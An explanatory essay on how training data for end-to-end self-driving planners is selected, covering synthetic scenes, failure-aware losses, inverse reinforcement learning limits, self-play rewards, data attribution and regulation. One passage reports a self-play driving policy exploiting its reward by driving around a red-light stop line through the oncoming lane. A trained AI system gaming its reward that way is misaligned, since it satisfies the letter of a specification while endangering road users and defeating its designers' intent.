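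Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SimScale*, applied perturbation to driving on a large scale. They started with about 100,000 real scenes and created new ones in four steps:

1. They moved the car along a slightly different path, ending up to 20 m ahead or behind and 2 m to the side of where the human driver was. They discarded paths that crashed or left the road.
2. They simulated how the surrounding traffic would react.
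3. From the new position, they generated a good trajectory for the policy to imitate.
4. They rendered what the car's cameras would have seen.

Two methods were used to generate the trajectory. The first found a human trajectory that led back towards the recorded drive, and produced 147,000 scenes. The second used a rule-based planner with exact data on the traffic, and produced 237,000. The table shows the effect of adding simulated scenes to the real ones.

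| Planner | Hard scenes, real data only | Hard scenes, with simulation | Varied scenes, real data only | Varied scenes, with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.4 | 30.2 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 | 32.6 | 84.2 | 85.9 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger version | 41.9 | 48.0 | 84.0 | 84.6 |

The hard test may exaggerate the benefit, because one of its two stages uses images rendered by the same technique as the training scenes. DiffusionDrive gained 6.3 points in that stage but only 0.8 in the other, which uses real camera images. The varied scenes are all real, though, and the smaller gains there are good evidence that the benefit isn't limited to rendered images.

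Generating trajectories that always returned to the recorded drive helped less than using a planner. The benefit levelled off earlier and at a lower score, because the planner's trajectories could include other ways out of a difficult position. Realistic traffic also helped: the larger GTRS-Dense scored 46.7 with 120,000 scenes in which other vehicles reacted and 45.6 with 141,000 in which they didn't.

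The simulated scenes also had drawbacks. In the rendered stage, one of DiffusionDrive's comfort scores fell from 72.8 to 31.9, so its planned movements probably became more abrupt. LTF, which outputs a single trajectory, started to get worse once there were as many simulated scenes as real ones. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the same starting scene having several correct answers, which a planner with only one output cannot represent.

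Shifting the car slightly also doesn't create every kind of danger. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* instead searches for scenes that a particular planner handles badly. It trains a simpler copy of the planner, adjusts scenes until the copy fails, then renders those scenes and trains the original planner on them. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that generators steered towards dangerous scenes may produce only a narrow set of cases, and that synthetic data can bias a planner unless developers filter the data and test the planner in closed loop.

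### Training on failures as negative examples

The weights in behaviour cloning can make a policy ignore a bad action, but they can't teach it to avoid that action. A negative weight wouldn't work, because the network could lower its loss without limit by making the action ever less likely. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a penalty that stops once the planner is far enough from the failure.

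For each recorded scene, they search a list of about 16,000 trajectories for ones that stay within an average of 0.3 to 1 m of the human's path but fail badly, for example by crashing or leaving the road. They found at least one for 85.8% of the training examples, so a fairly small change can often make good driving dangerous. They couldn't get these failures from their own planner, because eight trajectories it generated for the same scene differed by only 2 cm on average.

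For each failure, the penalty is

$$\max(0,\ 0.9\,a - d),$$

where $a$ is the distance between the failure and the human's path, and $d$ the distance between the failure and the planner's path. If a failure is 0.8 m from the human's path and the planner comes within 0.5 m of it, the penalty is 0.22. A planner that exactly follows the human has $d = a$ and pays nothing, so the penalty doesn't conflict with imitation.

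A second part of the training teaches the network to tell the human's path from the failures in the same scene. The resulting planner scored 40.4 on the same kind of hard scenes that Tian and colleagues used, about 4% more than the best comparable planner. On the varied scenes it scored 93.3, compared with 92.9 for the best of the others. The same evaluator that chose the failures also produced these scores, so some improvement is unsurprising. A test in HUGSIM, a different simulator that the planner had not trained in, is more convincing. The planner scored 30.6 there, compared with 27.2 for a similar planner called DriveWAM.

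Zhang and colleagues' method does not need examples of human failures, so they could use it on a log of only careful drivers. But the recorded traffic in the evaluator cannot react, so the evaluator can count an acceptable merge as a crash, and the planner then learns to avoid that merge.

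## Does choosing the data put hand-specified values back into imitation?

Almost every way of choosing demonstrations relies on somebody's idea of good driving, in the form of a grade, a braking threshold or a penalty for crashes. That suggests an argument:

1. Imitation without selection reproduces what drivers do.
2. Selecting some driving over other driving requires a standard of better and worse.
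3. The logs do not supply that standard.
4. People therefore supply it, and the policy ends up with their values.

The argument that choosing the data puts hand-specified values back into imitation is mostly right. But some selection needs no standard of good driving, and a policy can fail to learn the values behind a filter.

### The unselected log

One objection is that a driving log is already a selection before anybody filters it. The recorded drivers own a particular make of car, live in particular places and drive at particular times, and a clone copies their habits.

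Suppose drivers in one city let pedestrians cross at 80% of unmarked crossings, and drivers in another city at 20%. The carmaker sold more cars in the second city, so 90% of the clips come from there. If the network can't tell the two cities apart, the clone yields 26% of the time, even though nobody judged the second city's drivers to be better. With equal numbers of clips from each city, it yields 50% of the time.

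The objection is correct, but it doesn't give developers a way to avoid choosing values. Sales figures can shape the policy as much as a filter can, and a developer who notices the 90/10 split has to keep it or change it. Equal shares are no more neutral than shares based on population or mileage.

### Selection that needs no standard of driving

A developer can drop duplicate clips, keep a random half of the log or add more clips of rain without judging how anyone drove. If the weight depends only on the situation, it cancels out of the earlier formula:

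$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_h(a \mid s)\,w(s)}{w(s)} = \pi_h(a \mid s).$$

Developers need a standard of better and worse driving only if they weight actions differently within the same situation. In practice, though, a network makes more mistakes in situations with little weight, so a developer who gives more weight to rain than to school zones has still decided which mistakes matter more.

Most methods that estimate quality from the data alone treat common or consistent driving as good, so whoever chooses one of them is also choosing that standard.

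### Why behaviour doesn't separate preferences from mistakes

The argument depends most on the claim that the logs don't supply the standard for choosing among them. If software could work out from the logs what drivers want, a developer could keep the driving that achieves it and discard the rest. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's reward function from their behaviour, cannot work without further assumptions.

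They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour $\pi = p(R)$ and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to find both $p$ and $R$. For any reward, some planner produces the observed behaviour, so the behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

In the merge example, 60 drivers wait and 40 go. What they prefer depends on which of them made a mistake.

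| Assumption | Drivers who prefer to wait |
|---|---|
| Nobody made a mistake | 60% |
| Half of those who went misjudged the gap | 80% |
| Half of those who waited were needlessly timid | 30% |

All three assumptions fit the log equally well, but the last one favours going. More clips would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The observer has no safe policy either, because for any policy it adopts, some possible reward makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

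### Simplicity

The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to take the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The driver wants nothing and acts this way regardless. ($R$ is zero everywhere.)
- The driver is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they did in each situation. ($R$ is 1 for the action taken and 0 for any other.)
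- The driver wants the opposite and always picks the worst action for getting it.

Any explanation has to reproduce the driver's behaviour, and these three add almost nothing to a description of that behaviour. A realistic explanation also has to include the driver's biases, such as how badly they misjudge the speed of a motorcycle compared with a truck.

Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the description only slightly longer. Choosing the simplest description therefore cannot even establish whether drivers want to crash or to avoid crashing.

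The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent one in which the realistic explanation is very short. The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture with only informal support. But the result about reversed signs doesn't depend on that conjecture and is enough to refute the appeal to simplicity.

The second absurd explanation also describes behaviour cloning, since a machine that maximises that reward copies the driver. The result is therefore a problem only when the developer wants the car to drive better than the people in the log, not just copy them. Developers usually select demonstrations because they want that improvement.

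### Shared assumptions and drivers' regret

People still recognize each other's mistakes. Anyone who sees a driver pull out in front of a truck assumes the driver misjudged the gap rather than wanted to crash. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share "normative assumptions", which they did not learn from observation alone.

The assumption that drivers don't want to crash is almost certainly true, and it is useful because it rules out a lot of bad driving. But it comes from people rather than from the log, so it supports the argument. It also doesn't determine how long a driver should wait to avoid a small risk.

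People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A rater's grade therefore depends on the rater as well as the driver. Raters in two countries could grade the same merges differently, which could lead to two different policies.

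A developer can also look for evidence beyond behaviour, for example by asking drivers what they regret. This is the best of the replies, because a driver who says "I misjudged that gap" provides the information that the video lacks.

Drivers don't regret all of their bad driving, though. Regret tends to follow bad outcomes, and nearly everyone who ran the amber light in the earlier example got through safely, so most probably don't regret it. A driver who deliberately cuts in and arrives early may not regret it either, even though the driver behind had to brake. Ratings from other road users would help identify such cases, but the developer would then have to decide how much their annoyance counts against the driver's time.

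Even if we could observe someone's reasoning directly, we would still have to interpret it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may think her cards are better and want his money, or she may think his are better and want to flatter him by letting him win. Someone who inspected her decision procedure could tell which only if they already knew what each part of it stood for.

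### A filter read as a reward

The claim that selection adds values also has a mathematical version. Weighted cloning produces a policy proportional to $\pi_h w$. A reward $r$, with a price $\beta$ for departing from human driving, produces one proportional to $\pi_h e^{r/\beta}$, as in the earlier derivation. The two policies are the same when

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log w(s,a).$$

Adding the same number to the reward of every action in a situation makes no difference.

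With a yes-or-no filter, an action's weight is the share of its clips that the filter keeps. In the merge example, the filter for smooth clips keeps 48 of the 60 clips in which the driver waits and 12 of the 40 in which the driver goes. The table gives the rewards that correspond to these and other shares, with $\beta$ = 5 seconds.

| Share of the action's clips kept | Equivalent reward |
|---|---|
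| 100% | 0 s |
| 80% (waiting) | −1.1 s |
| 30% (going) | −6.0 s |
| 1% | −23 s |
| 0.1% | −35 s |
| 0% | −∞ |

The filter therefore has the same effect on the policy as a reward that is 4.9 seconds higher for waiting than for going. The earlier advantage-weighted example used a difference of 5 seconds and the same $\beta$, and also produced a car that waits 80% of the time. The reviewer only marked clips as smooth or rough, without thinking about time, but those labels had the same effect as a reward written by an engineer.

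Filtering out every example of an action is equivalent to giving that action a reward of negative infinity, which no benefit can outweigh. Few people would write such a reward deliberately. Suppose 100 clips show a child running into the road, and 90 drivers brake hard while 10 swerve into the oncoming lane. A filter against hard braking removes the 90, so the clone always swerves, as if its reward forbade braking hard for a child.

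One limit of reading a filter this way is that the seconds depend on $\beta$, which plain filtering doesn't have. With $\beta$ = 50 seconds, the same filter would make waiting better by 49 seconds, so a filter determines only the ratio of reward to $\beta$.

The formula also applies to unintended changes. If a disk failure deleted 20% of the clips of waiting and 70% of the clips of going, the equivalent reward would be the same as the reviewer's, but it would not reflect anyone's values. The formula describes how a selection changes the policy, but whether the selection expresses a judgement depends on how it was made.

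### When chance breaks the equivalence

The equivalence can fail when a developer weights whole recordings by how they turned out. Suppose only one decision matters, and $W$ is the weight that a recording gets once its outcome is known. Cloning on the weighted recordings gives

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_h(a)\;\mathbb{E}[W \mid a].$$

A policy that maximised the reward $\beta \log W$, with the same price for departing from human driving, would instead be

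$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_h(a)\;e^{\,\mathbb{E}[\log W \mid a]}.$$

If each action has only one possible outcome, the two formulas agree. Otherwise the first gives more weight to actions with variable outcomes, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms.

Suppose drivers take a cautious action half the time and a gamble the other half. Recordings of the cautious action always get a weight of 0.5, while recordings of the gamble get 1 or 0.1 with equal probability. The clone gambles 52% of the time, slightly more than the drivers, and the reward-maximising policy gambles 39% of the time.

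The difference is much larger with a filter that drops crashes. At the late amber light, such a filter corresponds to an infinite penalty for crashing, so a policy that maximised this reward would never run the light. But the clone runs it about as often as people do, because only one run in 1,000 ends in a crash. With $\beta$ = 20 seconds, the filter acts like a 0.02-second penalty for running the light.

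A developer who discards every crash doesn't think 0.02 seconds is worth risking one, so the last step of the argument is too strong. People set the standard for selecting the data, but the policy learns the action frequencies that the selection produces, and these can be very different from what those people value. Weighting each action by its average outcome, as a learned value function does, brings the policy closer to what they value.

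### Hand-written code in data preparation

In a conventional self-driving system, hand-written "glue code" connects the parts. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) argue in *Autonomous decisions* that end-to-end driving shifts this code, along with its bugs, into preparing the training data. One of their examples is removing rolling stops from the data so that the car doesn't learn them. Developers often describe end-to-end driving as free of glue code, which Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz call a misconception.

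Their other example is software that automatically labels recordings with the correct positions of vehicles and other objects. Mobileye uses such software itself. This code is also hand-written, but it involves few value judgments, because whether a parked van is present is a matter of fact. The removal of rolling stops is better evidence for the argument, since somebody had to decide that a common human habit was wrong.

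Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also suggest that bugs may be easier to find in a car's code than in data curation. This is plausible because an engineer can test a rule in the car by simulating one approach to a stop sign, while a mistake in a filter shows up only after training, as a change in how often the car does something. Suppose a script should drop clips in which the driver exceeds the limit by more than 10 mph, but it reads the threshold in km/h and so drops every clip more than about 6 mph over the limit. The resulting car drives slightly slower than intended, and nobody may notice.

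But moving a rule into the data changes what the rule does. A rule in the car applies every time, whereas a filter only changes how likely an action is. In the earlier calculation, even very heavy weights for full stops left some failures. The post doesn't measure how much curation code end-to-end developers write, but it shows that "no glue code" poorly describes a system whose developers filter its data.

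### What examples can teach without rules

End-to-end developers' strongest answer is that examples convey judgement that nobody can write down. A reviewer can recognise a good merge without being able to say how far the car should creep forward, or how its speed should change if the driver behind hesitates. The reviewer only has to decide whether to include the merge, because the recorded driver's actions supply those details.

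A rough calculation indicates that most of the detail in the policy comes from the drivers. A filter that keeps a share $k$ of the clips can move the policy away from the human drivers by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most $\log_2(1/k)$ bits per clip on average. The filter for smooth merges keeps 60%, so its limit is 0.74 bits, and its actual effect on the choice between waiting and going is 0.13 bits. By comparison, picking one trajectory from a list of 16,000, like the one Zhang and colleagues searched for failures, takes up to 14 bits.

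Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) also provide some experimental evidence in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They trained driving policies through *self-play*, in which copies of a policy practise driving among themselves in a simulator. The reward was +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They trained some policies on this reward alone, and others with an added penalty for departing from a policy cloned from 30 minutes of human driving.

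| | Reward only | With 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Leaving the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Reached the destination without either kind of failure | 96.7% | 96.8% |

The tests used recorded traffic, and the last row counts any collision as a failure, whoever caused it. Half an hour of examples made the policy much better at avoiding collisions with people in the recordings, without a written rule about how to treat them. But the overall success rate hardly changed, because the policy left the road more often.

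Even here, Cornelisse and colleagues selected their data, using only the trajectory of the self-driving car that recorded each scene, because it is "typically the highest-quality". They also warn that so little data may have been enough because Waymo's recordings are homogeneous. Training on more varied drivers might require more data and more decisions about whom to copy.

The argument from examples has two weaknesses. First, bits don't measure importance, since a choice as important as whether to stop for a pedestrian takes at most one bit. Second, a strict selection can have a large effect. Keeping 3% of drivers, as Li Auto did, raises the limit to about 5 bits if all drivers drive equal amounts.

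The number of selections can also grow over time. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz imagine a fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, with 1,000 equally rare kinds of failure and one failure a day across the fleet. Making failures ten times rarer means fixing about 900 of the 1,000 kinds by retraining. They estimate that this would take around three years, but on their own assumptions it would take more than six, because failures appear less often after each fix. If somebody has to decide what the car should have done each time, that adds up to about 900 decisions, which is more than "a few selections".

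### Whose values they are

Another objection is that values taken from raters or the law aren't the engineers' own. This is often true. Tesla's engineers trained the car to stop fully because regulators insisted, and passengers' tastes probably influence what people mean by a five-star driver.

The argument is only that people supply the standard, so it still holds despite this objection. "Hand-specified" is also accurate, because engineers usually have to turn a borrowed standard into a threshold. The UN's two models of a competent driver show how much that choice can matter. Raters also need instructions and a cutoff, and some companies, such as Li Auto, set their own standards.

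Another reply is that the argument is correct but isn't a criticism, because there is nothing wrong with specifying values if the developer does it well. Removing drunk drivers from the log is a value judgement, for example, but few people would object to it. The argument refutes only the claim that imitation makes such judgements unnecessary.

This reply is right, but choosing well is harder when you can't see the consequences. The reviewer who marked merges as smooth or rough set a trade-off of 4.9 seconds without knowing it, whereas an engineer who writes a reward has to pick the number.

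### Gigaflow's written reward

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy entirely by self-play in a simulator called Gigaflow, with no human demonstrations and a reward they wrote by hand. Training covered 1.6 billion km of simulated driving and took less than ten days on eight GPUs. The policy beat the best previous systems on three benchmarks, and in a long test among copies of itself it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. All of these results are from simulation.

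The reward has nine terms. During training, many of their weights vary between simulated drivers, and each driver receives its own weights as input, so some drivers are cautious and others often run red lights. For the long test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues fixed the weights to favour safety. The table shows the reward values for some events at those weights.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 |
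| Collision at 10 m/s | −4 |
| Leaving the road | −3 |
| Crossing the stop line at a red light | −1 |
| Exceeding one limit on acceleration or jerk, per time step | −0.05 |
| Driving forwards in the lane at more than 2.5 m/s, per second | +0.0025 |

Anyone can read these values and disagree with them. A collision at 10 m/s carries the same penalty as running four red lights, and hitting a pedestrian carries the same penalty as hitting a car at the same speed. A filtered log contains such trade-offs too, but nobody has written them down.

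Even with an open reward, some values are set elsewhere. Training discounts later rewards by 0.1% for each 0.3-second step, so a ten-second wait reduces the value of everything after it by 3.3% and a one-minute wait by 18%. A policy trained with long red lights might learn to run them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues prevented this by limiting red lights to ten seconds, so the policy stops at red lights partly because of a time limit in the simulator.

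The written description can also be unclear. The paper's main text says that the reward penalises running red lights or stop signs, but the formula's description mentions only red lights. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), who built a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu, point out in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* that the earlier paper makes conflicting claims about stop lines. Their own reward doesn't penalise crossing a stop line without stopping, because their map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs.

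Without that penalty, their policy learned to stop only when another vehicle was approaching. They watched 117 stop-sign violations in the CARLA simulator. In 62%, the car didn't need to interact with another vehicle. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the other 14%, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation. The reward for avoiding collisions had taught the policy to give way most of the time, but not to obey the sign itself.

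Their policy also learned to run some red lights without a penalty. The penalty applied when the car crossed a line that covered only its own lane, so the car sometimes drove around the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. In most of the others, the light turned red after the car had crossed the line. CARLA counts this as a violation under certain conditions, but their reward did not.

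Few human drivers avoid a red light by using the oncoming lane, so human data would discourage a policy from exploiting that loophole. Discouraging such behaviour is the main advantage of imitation over a written reward. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that a policy trained only to reach its destination safely could learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. They consider tuning Gigaflow's nine reward terms labour-intensive, although its developers call the reward minimalistic. *SPACeR* (2025) also warns that policies trained only to maximise a reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people, and uses a large reference model to add a reward for human-like behaviour.

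More training doesn't remove the need for these choices. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compared a simple reward with one that added terms such as comfort and lane alignment. Longer self-play was not enough with either reward to make the planner drive equally well in a different kind of simulated traffic. The paper recommends Gigaflow's approach of varying the reward weights between drivers.

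Developers also disagree on which values to specify. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan does not penalise running one and strongly rewards progress. Gigaflow's penalty for running a red light is a quarter of its penalty for a collision at 10 m/s.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest that a developer could adjust the weights after training until the policy drives like "an ideal logged driver". The developer would first have to choose that driver from a log, using human grades, a safety score or some other standard.

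## Can outsiders see which values the data selection contains?

Outsiders can read Gigaflow's reward and object to it, but values that enter a policy through a data filter are harder for them to inspect.

Suppose a self-driving car is passing parked cars on a residential street with a 40 km/h limit, where a child may step out between two of them. If the car starts braking at 8 m/s² one second after the child appears, it stops within 7.5 m from 20 km/h, 12.7 m from 30 km/h and 18.8 m from 40 km/h. But driving slowly holds up the cars behind, since 100 m takes 18 seconds at 20 km/h and 9 seconds at 40 km/h. All three speeds are legal, so somebody has to weigh the risk against the delay.

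The parked cars example comes from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?* They argue that how a car makes such trade-offs must be transparent, so that "society, through regulation, should have a say", but they doubt that regulators could ever dictate the exact behaviour of an end-to-end system. In a 2024 post, they also claim that bugs may be harder to find in data curation than in a car's code. These claims suit Mobileye, which sells a rival to Tesla's approach, and neither post tests them.

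### A rule, a reward and a filter

If a written rule limited the car to 25 km/h within 2 m of a parked vehicle, anyone who read it would know the intended speed.

A reward could instead charge the policy for both time and danger. Suppose each metre costs $1/v + kv^2$, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second, the first term is travel time, and the second grows with the energy of an impact. The cost is lowest at

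$$v = (2k)^{-1/3}.$$

With $k$ = 0.00146, the best speed is 25 km/h. Doubling the penalty only lowers it to 20 km/h, which few people would guess from reading the reward. A real reward has more terms, so the developer usually has to train the policy to find out how fast it drives.

A filter may not state a speed that outsiders can read. For example, reviewers might keep the clips that look "smooth and efficient", and some might reject clips of the slowest drivers because they seem hesitant.

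| Speed past the parked cars | Clips recorded | Clips kept | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 300 | 120 | 30% | 17% |
| 30 km/h | 500 | 400 | 50% | 57% |
| 40 km/h | 200 | 180 | 20% | 26% |

The filter makes the clone pass at 40 km/h more often and at 20 km/h much less often, although nobody decided that it should.

| | Written rule | Reward term | Data filter |
|---|---|---|---|
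| Who can read it | Anyone with the rule | Anyone with the reward, but the speed takes work to find | Anyone with the criteria, but the speed also depends on the recorded drivers |
| How to test it | Run the rule on simulated streets, then test the car | Train a policy and test it | Train policies with and without the filter and compare them |
| How to change it | Edit the number and retest | Edit the weight, retrain and retest | Edit the filter, retrain and retest, if the log has enough slow clips |
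| Who can explain the speed | Whoever set the limit | Whoever set the weights | Nobody alone, since it depends on the reviewers, their instructions and the drivers |

Legal responsibility is simpler. Under the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, the manufacturer remains responsible for the system's safety even after an authority approves it. This applies whether the system's values come from the selected data or from another part of its design. But a manufacturer will find it hard to defend the car's speed if it can't explain why the car chose it.

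The comparison only partly supports Mobileye's first claim. A rule is easy to publish, but a rule in a company's private code is as hidden as a filter. The rule also works only if the car recognises the parked vehicles, and it usually does this with software trained on data.

### Testing the car instead of its data

The best reply to Mobileye is that outsiders can measure how fast a car passes parked vehicles without knowing why it drives at that speed. The Belgian road-safety group that caught Tesla's system speeding near Brussels didn't need Tesla's training data. When the carmakers' association OICA presented CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) at the UN, its expert made a related argument that existing vehicle regulations still worked for machine learning as carmakers then used it. OICA's members would bear the cost of new rules, but the reply to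 Mobileye is largely right for common situations. Testing can also reveal effects that the developer never intended.

Tests are much worse at detecting rare behaviour. If a policy speeds past parked cars once in 1,000 passes, a tester who watches 100 passes has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. It takes about 3,000 clean passes to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Mobileye's target with carmakers is ten million hours between critical interventions, and showing through test driving alone that a car meets it would take about 30 million hours without a critical intervention. Cars with written rules have the same problem, though engineers can also inspect the rules.

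A regulator who sees only average scores could also approve of a change that makes a planner do worse in many scenes. When Xu and colleagues added the full synthetic pool in the PAD experiments, one planner's average score rose slightly, but the planner did worse than before in 32.2% of the test scenes. For another planner, the share was 51.0%.

A test also can't show which drivers the developer removed from the data. A car that passes at 30 km/h may be copying what most people do, or its developer may have removed the drivers who passed at 20. The child is in the same danger either way, but residents who want slower cars would have a better case if they knew the log contained slower drivers.

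### Documenting the selection

The cheapest check is for the developer to write down what it selected. "We keep high-quality driving" is too vague to help anyone. Useful documentation would include:

- the reviewers' instructions, or the exact formula and cutoff
- whether the filter drops drivers, trips, clips or moments
- how many clips it kept and dropped in each kind of situation, broken down by what the driver did

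The counts are the most important part of the table above because they show that the filter removes 60% of the slowest passes, which an outsider couldn't predict from the phrase "smooth and efficient". Publishing such a table wouldn't reveal any customer's trips. Its usefulness would still depend on the developer's honesty and choice of categories, since a table that combined residential streets with main roads would hide the effect.

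Documentation also makes behavioural tests more efficient. Suppose the right speed depends on the light, the weather, the width of the gap, the people on the pavement and the traffic behind, with four levels of each. Testing each of the 1,024 combinations 100 times would take 102,400 passes. If the documentation shows that the filter mostly dropped slow passes near pedestrians, testers can start with passes near pedestrians.

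The scenarios have to include the moments before anything goes wrong. An example table in the EU's 2022 rules matches events to responses, such as yielding, slowing down or stopping for a pedestrian who crosses outside a crosswalk. It has no entry for passing a row of parked cars with nobody in sight, when the car has to choose its speed.

### Retraining without the filter

Documentation shows how a filter changed the data. The developer can test the filter's effect on driving by training two policies that differ only in the filter and running both on the same simulated street.

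In the example, the two cloned policies would pass at 40 km/h in 20% and 26% of cases. A tester would need about 840 passes by each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, which is easy in a simulator. But training the same policy twice can also produce differences, so the developer needs to train each policy several times.

The earlier CARLA experiment that kept 51% of the frames is a small example of this check. Nobody seems to have published such a check for a driving-quality filter on a fleet log. Outsiders can't run it because they have neither the log nor the computing power, but a regulator could ask the developer to run it and report the results.

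Retraining can also isolate the effect of particular groups of recordings. *D'BEAST* (2026) describes earlier work by Deshmukh and colleagues, who retrained a reinforcement learning agent leaving out one cluster of trajectories at a time, some of them hazardous, to see which ones its decisions depended on. *D'BEAST* replays a driving agent's training log exactly, and can remove either a whole training update or only the penalty attached to an event. This can separate the effect of an experience from the effect of the value somebody assigned to it. Plain imitation has no penalty to remove, so this separation isn't possible there.

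### Tracing a fast pass to training clips

*Data attribution* works in the other direction, from a behaviour back to the examples that produced it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines it as estimating how a measure of performance would change if a training example were left out. The exact method is to retrain without each example in turn, which for a million clips means a million training runs. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that researchers therefore use *influence functions*, the kind of estimate that CUPID makes for robots:

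$$I_{ij} = -\,g_j^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the training loss on clip $i$, the direction of parameter change that increases that loss fastest. The gradient $g_j$ is the same for scene $j$, the one under investigation, and $H$ describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the trained parameters. If $I_{ij}$ is negative, giving clip $i$ more weight in training lowers the loss in scene $j$.

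To investigate a pass at 40 km/h, an auditor would use that pass as scene $j$. The clips with the most negative values made the pass more likely. If most of them came from wide main roads, the network has probably failed to distinguish those roads from residential streets. If most came from residential streets, it has learned what the drivers there did.

PAD applies this method to driving planners. Because $H$ is too large to compute for a whole network, Xu and colleagues consider only the part that produces the trajectory. They compress the gradients at random and approximate $H$ from the compressed gradients. They then combine the influences with the planner's scores on a separate set of scenes to give each clip a single value.

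To check the values, they sorted the synthetic demonstrations into five equal groups and retrained the planner without each group in turn. Removing either of the two lowest-valued groups raised the score from 84.31, by 0.70 and 1.41 points. Removing any of the other three lowered it, by 1.30 points for the highest-valued group. The rank correlation between a group's value and the change in score after removing it was −0.9. The reported p-value of 0.037 comes from an approximation that is poor for five groups, and an exact two-sided test gives 0.083. The result is encouraging, but it validates the values only for groups of clips, not for single clips.

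The values of the same 208,413 demonstrations hardly agreed across three planners, with rank correlations of 0.03 to 0.11. For any two planners, 14.6% to 15.5% of the clips in either's top quarter were in both, compared with about 14.3% for two random quarters. An auditor therefore needs the network used in the car, because a trace through a similar one could identify mostly different clips.

A more basic weakness of ordinary attribution is that it traces behaviour only to clips in the training set, while a filter works by removing clips. PAD suggests a way around this because it estimates the effect of *adding* clips that the planner hasn't trained on. A developer could use this approach to estimate whether putting the slow passes back would slow the car down, but nobody can check this if the developer has deleted the rejected clips.

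### What regulators can demand

As of late 2026, none of the four major jurisdictions clearly requires developers to disclose how they choose human driving for training.

The UN's June 2026 regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as No. 185, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation require manufacturers to present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after sale than on pass/fail tests. An authority reviewing a safety case could presumably ask how the developer chose its clips. But NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) does not list training data in its outline of the draft's main provisions.

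The UN regulation on automated driving systems binds the countries that apply it, and Inside Global Tech expects the EU to be one of them (*UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The regulation excludes driver-assistance systems, so it wouldn't cover a supervised system such as Tesla's FSD, even if that system learned from selected human driving.

The European Union's 2022 rules require manufacturers to explain a system's control strategies to approval authorities and show how they developed its logic. Manufacturers can keep some confidential analysis on their own premises, but they must let the authorities inspect it. An authority could use these powers to ask about a data filter, but the public wouldn't see the answer.

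The rules directly mention data processing only for "continuous learning algorithms", which probably excludes most driving policies. According to a document on GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems don't learn incrementally on the road, and retraining creates a new version that has to be validated and assessed again.

**United Kingdom.** The closest provision seems to be the tenth draft safety principle, which may not cover training data.

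**United States.** The country has no federal safety rule for automated driving systems, according to Inside Global Tech's May 2026 overview, and it would have to decide separately whether to adopt the UN text. NHTSA requires reports of incidents involving automated and driver-assistance systems, and has streamlined this requirement to focus on safety-critical information. It can also question a company during an investigation, as it did with Tesla. In July 2026 it began collecting comments on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and data governance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Comments close in July 2027 at the earliest.

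China's representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the country's regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. The published minutes give no details, so it's unclear whether any of these provisions concern training data.

These rules may change. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN working group consider specific requirements for end-to-end systems, because their decisions are hard to inspect, to reproduce and to explain after an accident. The Netherlands proposed an "AI Management System", which would check a company's processes across the whole data lifecycle. This proposal comes closest to regulating data selection, but a company with orderly processes can still filter out slow drivers. Final proposals for amending the UN rules are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

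### What developers publish

Most of what outsiders know about data selection at carmakers comes from interviews and journalism. Tesla's instruction to its labelers and Li Auto's list of disqualifying habits both became known this way, but Li Auto's list did not include how many sudden stops disqualified a driver. Waymo's published rules for raters cover a public research dataset, not the data that trains its robotaxis.

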